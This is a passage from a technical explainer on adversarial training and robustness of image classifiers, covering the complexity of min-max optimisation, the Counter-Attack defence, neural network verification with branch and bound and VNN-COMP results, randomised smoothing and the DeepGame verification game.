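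Whether gradient steps reach a local minimax point can depend on how fast each player moves. If both players take steps of 0.1 in the last example, the distance from zero grows by about 6% per step in the long run. If the learner's steps are ten times smaller, the distance shrinks by about 9% per step. This remedy is called *timescale separation*. Running seven attack steps for every learner step, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, has a similar effect. Timescale separation does not help with the payoff *xy*, where players taking steps of sizes *a* and *b* still spiral outward by a factor of √(1 + *ab*) per step until one reaches its limit.

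A search for points where both slopes vanish can also miss the leader's best choice. Jin and colleagues give the example of the payoff 0.2*xy* − cos *y*, with *y* between −2π and 2π. The leader's best choice is *x* = 0, where π and −π tie as the attacker's best replies. At *y* = π, the payoff still has a slope of about 0.63 in *x*, so a learner who considered only that reply would lower *x*. The attacker would then switch to −π and the payoff would rise, as in the earlier example with tied attacks.

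Jin and colleagues also show that some games have no local minimax point. The leader's global solution is guaranteed to be a local minimax point if every local maximum of the attacker's payoff is also a global maximum and the payoff curves downward around it.

### Problems whose solutions always exist

Results on the difficulty of these games mostly use a weaker target than any of the above. A pair (*x*, *y*) is *ε-stationary* if, for all permitted alternatives *x*′ and *y*′,

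$$\nabla_x f(x,y)^{\top}(x'-x) \ge -\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_y f(x,y)^{\top}(y'-y) \le \varepsilon$$

At a stationary pair, neither player can expect to gain more than ε from a move, judging by the current slopes. Here ε is the required accuracy, not the attacker's limit. Local saddle points and local minimax points are stationary pairs, so if stationary pairs are hard to find, those points are too.

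For a single function, the matching task is easy because the function's value measures progress. Suppose the loss starts at most 1 above its minimum and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1. While the gradient is longer than ε, a step of size 1 lowers the loss by at least ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. For ε = 0.01 that is 20,000 steps, however many parameters the model has. With two opposed players, the payoff doesn't measure progress in this way, because the learner's step lowers it and the attacker's raises it again. The spiral around zero shows that the players can end further from the solution after many rounds in which each step was an improvement for the player who took it.

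*PPAD* is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take very long. In its model problem, End-of-the-Line, there are, for example, 2³⁰⁰ points, some of them joined by arrows, and a short program that gives the points before and after any given one. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. One point is known to start a line. That line must end because the number of points is finite, and the task is to find its end or either end of any other line. Following the arrows works, but the line may run through more points than there are atoms in the observable universe.

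A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for End-of-the-Line, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for End-of-the-Line, and most specialists doubt that one exists. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete.

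### From joint limits to separate ones

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that a stationary pair always exists and that the problem of finding one is in PPAD. It also proves that the problem is PPAD-hard when the players' choices must satisfy a joint constraint, such as a rule that *x* and *y* must stay close together.

In adversarial training, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, whatever parameters the learner picks. An attack plan for *N* CIFAR-10 images is a list of 3,072 × *N* numbers, each with its own fixed range, and the parameters have ranges of their own. Mathematicians call these separate ranges *product constraints*.

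The distinction matters because the proof relied heavily on the joint constraints. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) simplified the argument in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. They showed that, under suitable joint constraints, solving the game can be PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, a case that is easy with separate constraints.

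In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the case that matters for adversarial training. They proved that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable of both players lies between 0 and 1. The problem remains hard at moderate accuracy, where 1/ε grows only as a power of the number of variables.

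That result relies on the belief that PPAD problems have no fast solution. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound without that assumption. It applies to any algorithm that learns about the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, which includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and their variants. In the worst case, the number of queries such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries.

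These constructions used complicated payoffs, but two papers from June 2026 independently showed that quadratic polynomials are enough to make the problem hard. The quadratic payoff *xy* is easy because it is linear in each player's choice. Difficulty arises from products of one player's own variables, such as *x*₁*x*₂, which curves upward in one direction and downward in another. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves hardness even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms.

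Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove the quadratic result using games between two teams. The members of a team share a payoff but choose independently, as several classifiers facing several attackers might. Linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds an equilibrium when each side has one player with finitely many options, but finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each side has two players.

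Games with very few variables can also be hard. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove that even when each player picks a single number, finding a stationary pair is at least as hard as every problem in *CLS*. This class is the part of PPAD whose problems can also be solved by local search, where some quantity improves at every step. A deterministic algorithm that uses only values and gradients needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error. Two more digits of accuracy therefore multiply the work by ten, while repeatedly halving an interval gains a digit for every three or four evaluations. The result concerns high precision. When a rough answer is enough, checking a grid of points is practical with only two variables.

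### How the proof with separate constraints works

Bernasconi and Castiglioni convert known PPAD-hard problems into a payoff function, so that every stationary pair gives a solution to one of them. Recent proofs about Nash equilibria made one player imitate the other. That technique fails in a zero-sum game, because when one player gains by staying close to the other, the other loses and has a reason to move away.

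The proof uses two puzzles. In *PureCircuit*, the task is to assign 0, 1 or "undetermined" to each node of a circuit with loops so that every gate's rule holds. In *LinVI*, a linear formula attaches an arrow to every point of a cube, and the task is to find a point from which no permitted move goes appreciably in the arrow's direction.

1. Each node of the circuit gets a block of the first player's variables and a matching block of the second player's. If the two blocks are far apart, the node's value is 1, and if they are close together, it is 0.
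2. For each node, a smooth function works out the value that its gate requires. This value multiplies a *linking term* in the payoff, which is meant to drive the node's two blocks apart when the value should be 1.
3. A node's variables also feed into later gates, which adds an unwanted amount Δ to their slopes. To cancel it, the proof makes *n* copies of the variables and adds a term *M*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² for copy *i*, where the numbers *M*ᵢ form an evenly spaced grid from negative to positive. The disturbance in copy *i* is then *M*ᵢ + Δ. If it is large, one player's variable chases the other's in the same direction until both are near the same end of their range. If *M*ᵢ is close to −Δ, the disturbance nearly vanishes and the linking term takes over.
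4. No linking term of the required form can always drive the blocks apart, because a fixed-point theorem guarantees some stationary points at which they coincide. The proof builds the linking term from a LinVI puzzle, so that finding such a point means solving the puzzle.

The third part works because Δ grows only as the logarithm of *n*, while the range of the grid grows in proportion to *n*. With enough copies, some must cancel the disturbance. At every stationary pair, either all the gates work and the distances encode a solution to PureCircuit, or one of the copies contains a solution to LinVI. Either way, a fast method for finding stationary pairs would solve a PPAD-hard problem.

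### Which games stay tractable

The best-understood exception is the *convex-concave* game, in which the payoff never curves downward in the learner's choice or upward in the attacker's. An algorithm can approximate the global solution of such a game, and the number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the number of variables and the digits of accuracy required.

Randomising over finite lists of models and attacks always produces a convex-concave game, because the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. But both lists have to be short enough to write down, and a full list of the permitted versions of even one CIFAR-10 image is far too long. In practice, someone has to search for the few attacks that matter.

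The problem also stops being hard if the payoff is *concave* in the attacker's choice, meaning that it never curves upward, because the attacker can then climb to the top without getting stuck on a lower peak. Even if the payoff has an arbitrary smooth shape in the learner's choice, the computation needed to find a local solution grows only as a power of 1/ε and the number of variables. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that a broad class of deterministic gradient methods needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ gradient computations, which nearly matches the best known algorithm. Ignoring constants, this is a million for ε = 0.01, compared with 10,000 for minimising a single function.

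The loss of a deep network is not generally concave in the perturbation to an image. It is closest to concave when the perturbation set is very small, where Mądry and colleagues often found the loss to be almost linear.

### Is it easier to lead?

As the concave case shows, a learner who leads can measure progress by the worst-case loss, a single function of the parameters that has no counterpart in the concurrent game. If the learner could compute the best attack exactly, it would face an ordinary minimisation problem, except that the function is not differentiable at some points. The remaining difficulty is computing that attack.

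In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) determined how hard it is to attack ReLU networks and to find parameters that withstand the attack. Here *f*_θ(*x*) denotes the output of a network with parameters θ on input *x*.

| Task | Condition to decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an image | There is a δ in *S* with *f*_θ(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*_θ(*x*) | NP-complete |
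| Prove an image safe | For every δ in *S*, *f*_θ(*x* + δ) = *f*_θ(*x*) | coNP-complete |
| Find robust parameters | There is a valid θ such that, for every δ in *S*, *f*_θ(*x* + δ) = *f*_θ(*x*) | Σ₂-complete |

A yes-or-no question belongs to *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. When the question is whether an attack exists, the altered image is the proof. *NP-complete* questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

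The attack is this hard because ReLU networks can compute any Boolean formula. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes "*a* and *b*", and 1 − *a* computes "not *a*". Every Boolean formula can be built from these two operations. When inputs have fixed precision, a steep ramp made of two ReLU units can turn each of them into exactly 0 or 1. If a network changes its answer only if the formula is true, and the attacker sets all of the formula's variables, then an adversarial example is an assignment that makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment is a classic NP-complete problem.

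The second task, checking that a model is robust, is the opposite of the first. It belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Here, a single adversarial example is that proof, but nobody knows how to give a short, easily checked proof of every true claim of robustness.

The third task has two quantifiers, "there is" followed by "for every", which puts it in the class Σ₂. Suppose the learner sets a switch *a*, the attacker sets a switch *b*, and the network fails if the two match. For every *b* the learner has a good *a*, but no single *a* is good for every *b*, which is the difference between max-min and min-max. If each player has 20 switches, trying every attack on one setting of the learner's switches takes about a million checks, while trying every attack on every setting takes about a trillion.

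If a standard conjecture holds, the third task is strictly harder than the first, so even a learner with a perfect, instant attack would have no fast method for finding robust parameters that works in every case.

Whether leading is easier than playing concurrently depends on the goal. Judged by complexity class, leading appears harder, because a fast method for NP problems would also solve every PPAD problem, while Σ₂ is thought to lie beyond NP. However, these results cover different problems. The PPAD results concern finding a pair that neither player can improve by a small move, and the model in such a pair may be poor. Marro and Lombardi's result concerns finding parameters that withstand every permitted change. If the goal is only to improve the current model, leading is easier whenever the learner can compute the strongest attack exactly, as it can with Balcan and colleagues' linear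 classifier or a concave payoff. With a deep network, the learner can usually only approximate that attack, and then it has no guarantee in either game.

The attacker's problem is easy to solve for some special models. For classifiers based on the sign of a quadratic polynomial, Marro and Lombardi cite an efficient algorithm that either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

### Checking each input at the time of use

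Finding robust parameters is hard for a learner who has to fix a defence before the attack. Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence that acts after the attack, called *Counter-Attack*. For each input, the defender runs an exact attack within a chosen radius. If this attack can change the network's answer, the defender flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower, more reliable judge, such as a person. Otherwise the network's answer stands.

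The defence works because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker moves an image *x* to *x*′ within the radius and the network's answer changes, then *x* is also within the radius of *x*′ and has a different answer. The defender's own attack on *x*′ is therefore sure to find a change of answer, so the attacker cannot replace one accepted answer with another.

To fool Counter-Attack, an attacker has to move further than the radius and find an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and every image near it must get the same wrong answer. This condition has the form "there is an *x*′ such that, for every *x*″ near it, ...", and Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether it can be met is Σ₂-complete. Running the defence is only as hard as an ordinary attack, so the computational advantage passes from the attacker to the defender. They also show that no defence that runs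 in polynomial time can gain this advantage, because attacking a polynomial-time classifier is at most an NP problem.

Counter-Attack also flags unaltered inputs near a decision boundary. Suppose a classifier on a line answers "plus" above 0 and "minus" elsewhere, and the radius is 1. If an attacker moves an input from 0.6 to −0.3, it is flagged, but an unaltered input at 0.6 is flagged too. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so Counter-Attack with the same limit would flag at least 18% of the unaltered images. An attacker can also deliberately cause refusals, which the guarantee does not count as failures.

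Exact attacks are slow, but quick ones weaken the guarantee. If a quick attack succeeds, the input is close to a boundary, but if it fails, the input may still be unsafe. A method that computes a lower bound on the distance to the boundary never accepts an unsafe input, but it may flag safe ones. Marro and Lombardi also expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker's limit is far above the radius. On the line, such an attacker could move 1.5 to −1.5, which the defence would accept because no boundary lies within the radius.

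### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All these theorems show only that some instances are hard. Marro and Lombardi choose a network to suit their proof, whether or not training would produce it. SAT solvers handle many large practical problems even though Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, so attacking a trained network may be similarly manageable. Marro and Lombardi reply that formulas with two quantifiers are much harder in practice than those with one, and conjecture that the same is true of robust training.

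The theorem about parameters is also narrow, because it requires only that a network give the same answer, right or wrong, throughout one image's perturbation set. If the learner may set every weight to zero, the task is trivial because the network gives the same answer everywhere. The hard instances restrict which parameters are valid, and in the proof the parameters stand for the learner's variables in a Boolean formula. A real learner has to find one network that is both correct and robust on thousands of images, and the theorem does not show how hard that is for typical data.

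Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect their result to the trouble practitioners have training generative adversarial networks and adversarial systems. The connection is weaker for robust image classifiers, because Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on altered training images fall steadily.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry they describe helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may contribute, but training against a weak attack can be enough to make a defence fail. When Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step attack with PGD in training, ordinary gradient descent found much more robust parameters for the same wide CIFAR-10 network.

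## What does a robustness verifier prove about the attacker?

A verifier works on the one-player attack. With the learner's parameters fixed, it looks for a proof that even the attacker's best response fails.

### Two bounds on the attacker's payoff

For a single image, let the attacker's payoff be minus the margin, so that an attack succeeds once the payoff reaches zero. Write *m* for the margin of the fixed model, δ̂ for a change that some attack has found, and *U* for a number that the verifier has proved no permitted change can exceed. Then

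$$-m(x+\hat\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}\,\big[-m(x+\delta)\big]\;\le\;U$$

The left inequality holds for any permitted change. If the left side is zero or more, the model fails on this image. If *U* is below zero, the image has a certificate. Otherwise the question is open, and a better attack or a tighter proof might settle it.

For a whole test set, the same reasoning gives measurable lower and upper bounds on the true accuracy under the best attack. The lower bound is the *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The upper bound is the adversarial accuracy under any attack that someone has run.

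Because a certificate covers the whole perturbation set, it holds whatever the order of moves. Let the payoff φ now be the error rate on a fixed set of test images, and let *U*(θ) be the share of those images without a certificate for model θ. No attack plan can push the error rate above *U*(θ), which gives

$$v\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\max_{A}\varphi(\theta',A)\;\le\;\max_{A}\varphi(\theta,A)\;\le\;U(\theta)$$

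where *v* is the value of the concurrent game, if it has one. Certifying one model therefore bounds the value of both games from above. Attacking one model does not bound them from below, because the learner might have a better model. In the example with edges and colours, an attack on model A reaches an error rate of 50%, although both games have lower values. A lower bound on the game needs an attack that hurts every model, such as the one that moves pairs of inputs from opposite classes to the same point.

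The certificate belongs to one set of parameters. If the learner retrains, even slightly, the proof has to be redone.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an input is a single number, originally 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two ReLU units, and its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The best attack moves the input to 1 or −1 and lowers the margin to 0.5, so the network still answers correctly. To prove that no attack can lower the margin further, a verifier needs a lower bound on the margin, which is the same as an upper bound on the attacker's payoff.

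*Interval bounds*, the method that needs the least computation, track the range of each unit separately. As *x* runs from −1 to 1, each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but doesn't prove robustness, because it doesn't rule out a negative margin. It is loose because it lets both units output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

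A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how the units depend on the input. If the input *z* of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the graph of the unit lies inside a triangle with corners at (*l*, 0), (0, 0) and (*u*, *u*). The top edge of this triangle gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1 for both units, so the first outputs at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x*, so the sum of the outputs is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the image has a certificate. The attack reached exactly 0.5, so that is the minimum margin and no further search is needed.

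*Splitting* gives the same answer. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs *x*, so the margin is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the units swap roles and the margin is again at least 0.5. Once the range is split at zero, even plain interval bounds are enough to prove this.

### Why a failed attack or a near-equilibrium is no substitute

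Doubling the weight of the second unit changes the margin to 1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(−*x*). A gradient attack that starts at 0.5 moves right, because that lowers the margin, and stops at 1 with a margin of 0.5, even with more steps. But at −1 the margin is −0.5, so the network is wrong there and is not robust. The attack misses this error and returns the same output as it did on the robust network.

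The point *x* = 1 also meets the attacker's condition for a stationary pair, the solution concept used in most of the hardness results. Judging by the slope there, the attacker could improve only by moving further right, which the limit forbids. Stationarity depends only on the slopes at one point, so it cannot rule out a better attack elsewhere.

A true approximate equilibrium is a stronger condition, under which neither player can gain more than ε by any change of strategy, however large. If the payoff is the error rate, the error rate under the best attack would then be at most ε above the measured one. But someone would first have to prove that the attacker has no reply that gains more than ε, which is the same problem the verifier has to solve. The bound would also apply only to the average over images. With 10,000 test images and ε = 0.01, up to 100 more images could fail, and the bound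 wouldn't show which ones.

### Relaxation, then branch and bound

In both examples so far, the relaxation happens to be exact. It usually isn't. Take a margin of

$$m(x) = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

with *x* again between −1 and 1. The second unit never outputs more than the first, so the smallest margin is 0.2 and the network is robust. A relaxation now needs a line above the second unit and a line below the first. The upper line is (*x* + 1)/4. For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, because α*x* is never above ReLU(*x*), and the choice of slope matters:

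- With α = 0, the margin is at least −0.3.
- With α = 1, it is at least −0.8.
- With α = ¼, the *x* terms cancel and the margin is at least −0.05.

Even the best available slope, ¼, doesn't give a proof, so the verifier splits the range of *x* at zero. On the negative half, both units output 0 and the margin is 0.2. On the positive half, the first unit outputs exactly *x*, and the upper line for the second unit tightens to *x*/2, so the margin is at least 0.2 + *x*/2. The margin is positive on both halves, so both are safe.

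This combination is called *branch and bound*.

1. Run an attack on the region. If it succeeds, stop and report the altered input.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin by relaxation. If the bound is positive, the region is safe.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the region and return to step 1 for each part.

The verifier can split the range of an input value, as here, or split a ReLU unit into two cases, on and off. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, while image verifiers usually split units. If the network has ten classes, each image needs nine proofs, one for each wrong class that might score higher than the correct one.

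*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) collects descriptions of the leading tools, most of which follow this pattern. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, as with α above, and includes the consequences of each split in its bounds. It runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from SAT solvers, which are programs that search for assignments that satisfy Boolean formulas. When a combination of "on" and "off" units leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the conflict and avoids repeating it.

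A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe case safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the first example shows. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear on that piece and a linear program finds its exact minimum. But thirty undecided units allow up to about a billion on-off combinations, which fits the earlier result that proving an image safe is coNP-complete.

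A tool can also give up soundness. SobolBox evaluates a network at many sampled inputs, improves the most extreme outputs by local search, and reports a property as true if none of the outputs violates it. This treats a lower bound on the attacker's payoff as an upper bound. In the 2025 competition, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from SobolBox and seven from all the other tools combined (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

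### How far verification reaches

The competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. All the tools run on cloud machines of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main track of 2025 it settled 2,575 cases, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It got one case wrong and left 208 open. The increase between the two years doesn't measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

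The 94% also flatters the field. Nearly a third of the cases come from a sentence-classification problem with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that set, its share is 91%. These are its 2026 results on some of the problems:

| Problem | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
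| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

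When researchers first checked the properties of the collision-avoidance networks, the harder properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN easily handled the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, but there were only 18 cases, and in some of them the attacker could change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their cases remained unsettled, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU unit is. The transformer benchmark also excluded cases that a basic relaxation could prove, so the unsettled share is weak evidence about an average image. No tool proved any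 property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict weights, and sometimes the outputs of units, to 1 and −1.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result warrants caution because the organisers' problem set excludes most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly called everything safe might lose no points there. ACT also gave ten answers elsewhere that counted as incorrect.

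Ladner and colleagues also describe a larger test of six networks whose training was designed to make them certifiable. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, about 5%. The consequences are clearest for two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 2/255:

| Network | Certified | Timed out | Range for true accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
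| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The narrower network has higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wider one may be more robust. The difference could come entirely from the verifier's time limit.

#### What the proofs add to an attack

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then a relaxation, and never splits the problem into subproblems. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of that gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs. So on ordinary trained networks, a standard attack finds most of the failures that any tool can find, and branch and bound serves mainly to prove that the remaining images are safe.

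That pattern does not hold when someone hides the counterexamples. SoundnessBench is a set of 60 artificial cases, many with counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of them, and SuperSimple found none. A user who relied on PGD alone would have seen all 60 attacks fail and had no evidence that any counterexamples existed.

#### Rounding and trust

Proofs usually ignore the rounding that computers do in arithmetic. In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same altered input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They first accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance as an alternative way of scoring. With a tolerance, however, a proof and a counterexample can both look correct, because a network may be safe for the stated limit and unsafe for a very slightly larger one. Under the 2026 rules, the input must obey the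 limit exactly. If the output falls short of violating the property by less than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verdict of "safe" currently depends on the verifier's own code, which can have bugs. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in 2026 with 3,108 settled cases and no wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

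### Randomised smoothing

The verifiers above have to follow bounds through every layer of a network. *Randomised smoothing* needs only the network's answers, so it can handle much larger models, but it certifies a different classifier. Given a network *f*, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input, asks *f* for its answer, and returns the answer that is most probable over all possible draws of the noise:

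$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is noise from a bell curve of standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each input value. If *f* gives the correct answer with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then *g* gives the correct answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share *p* of its area.

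The reason is that after a small move, the cloud of noisy inputs still mostly overlaps the original cloud. The noisy inputs that *f* gets wrong have a total probability of at most 1 − *p*. In the worst case for the learner, they reach that limit and all lie as far as possible in the direction the attacker moves, so the wrong region has a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original input. The probability of a wrong answer grows as the attacker moves towards this boundary, and it reaches one half when the centre of the cloud is on the boundary.

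Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 and *f* answers correctly on all of 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. If *f* answers correctly on all of 100,000 copies, the radius is still only about 0.95.

The 99.9% refers to the sampling, not to the chance that an attack fails. On average, at most about one image in a thousand will get an estimate of *p* that is too high, and the certificates of the others hold against every attack within the radius. The certificate doesn't cover *f* without the noise, which an attacker may be able to fool easily. A deployed system also has to estimate *g* from a finite number of draws, so its answer can occasionally differ from the certified one.

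A Euclidean radius of 0.62 can't be compared directly with the usual limit of 8/255, because the radius bounds the total change to an image while the usual limit applies to each value separately. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. The radius of 0.62 guarantees safety only when the limit per value is at most about 2.8/255.

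### When verification itself is a game

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) turns the verification of a single image into a two-player game. Its tool, DeepGame, divides the image into separate features, such as sky, trees, cat and grass. Player I picks a feature, and Player II then changes one value inside it by a fixed step τ. They repeat this until the network's answer changes to a particular wrong class or the image has moved further than a set distance *d* from the original. The result of the game is the distance between the final image and the original.

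The learner's network is fixed throughout, and neither player is the learner. Player II always wants the distance to be small, and the meaning of the game depends on what Player I wants.

If Player I also wants a small distance, the two cooperate as a single attacker, and the value of the game is the *maximum safe radius*, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If Player I wants a large distance, the two compete, and Player I steers Player II towards the features where changes do the least damage. The value of the game then measures the *robustness of features*. This value is never smaller than the maximum safe radius.

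Wu and colleagues give an example from a simpler version of the game, in which Player I picks one feature and cannot switch, and distance is the number of pixels changed. An attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the image needs only two to fool the network. An attacker confined to the sky or the cat needs three, one confined to the trees needs four, and one confined to the grass needs five. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2 and the feature robustness is 5. An attacker who can change four pixels will succeed if free to choose where, but not if confined to the grass. An attacker who can change seven will succeed whichever feature it is confined to.

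#### From a grid to a guarantee

With steps of fixed size, the players can reach only a grid of images. To say anything about the images in between, DeepGame assumes that the network is *Lipschitz continuous*: for each class *c* there is a constant ħ such that

$$|N(x',c)-N(x,c)|\;\le\;\hbar_c\,\|x'-x\|$$

where *N*(*x*, *c*) is the network's confidence that *x* belongs to class *c*. In words, the confidence cannot change faster than a known rate. Common network layers satisfy this, though finding a small valid constant is difficult.

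Suppose both Lipschitz constants are 2 and the grid points are 0.1 apart in the ℓ∞ distance. Every image is then within 0.05 of a grid point, and over that distance the gap between two confidences can shrink by at most (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.2. If the gap at a grid point is above 0.2, every image within 0.05 of that point gets the same label. If this holds for all the grid points, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point exceeds the true safe radius by at most half the grid spacing. For a Euclidean distance, the error is at most half the diagonal of a grid cell, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 28 times the spacing.

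The condition is harder to meet than it looks. If there is an adversarial example within *d*, two classes tie somewhere on the way to it. Some grid point lies within half a cell of that tie, and its gap can't be larger than the Lipschitz constants allow over that distance. That grid point passes the test only if the tie lies exactly halfway between grid points and the confidences change at the maximum rate. A finer grid doesn't change this. The argument works better as a one-sided guarantee that the image is safe out to the first grid point whose gap is too small.

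#### Bounds on distance

DeepGame measures distance, so attacks and proofs give the opposite bounds from those they give on the payoff. An attack gives an upper bound on the safe radius, since the nearest adversarial example is at least as close as the one found, and a proof gives a lower bound.

For the upper bound, DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in board-game programs. It plays many partly random games, spends more time on promising moves, and records the closest adversarial example found so far. In the competitive game, one adversarial example doesn't give an upper bound, because Player I could have chosen a different feature. The search therefore has to cover Player I's other choices.

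The lower bound in the cooperative game comes from the A\* algorithm, which always extends the partial game with the smallest estimated final distance. If the estimates are never too high, the smallest one among the unfinished games is a lower bound for the grid, and it rises as the search continues. The Lipschitz constants are used to keep the estimates from being too high. For example, if the gap at some image is 0.6 and both constants are 2, the nearest image with a different answer is at least 0.6/4 = 0.15 away. In the competitive game, the lower bound comes from alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique from computer chess.

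Both bounds are available at any point in the search, and they would meet if the search finished. It won't finish on a real image because the game tree is too large. Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree has roughly 1,000²⁰ positions for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet.

### How close do attacks come to the exact distance?

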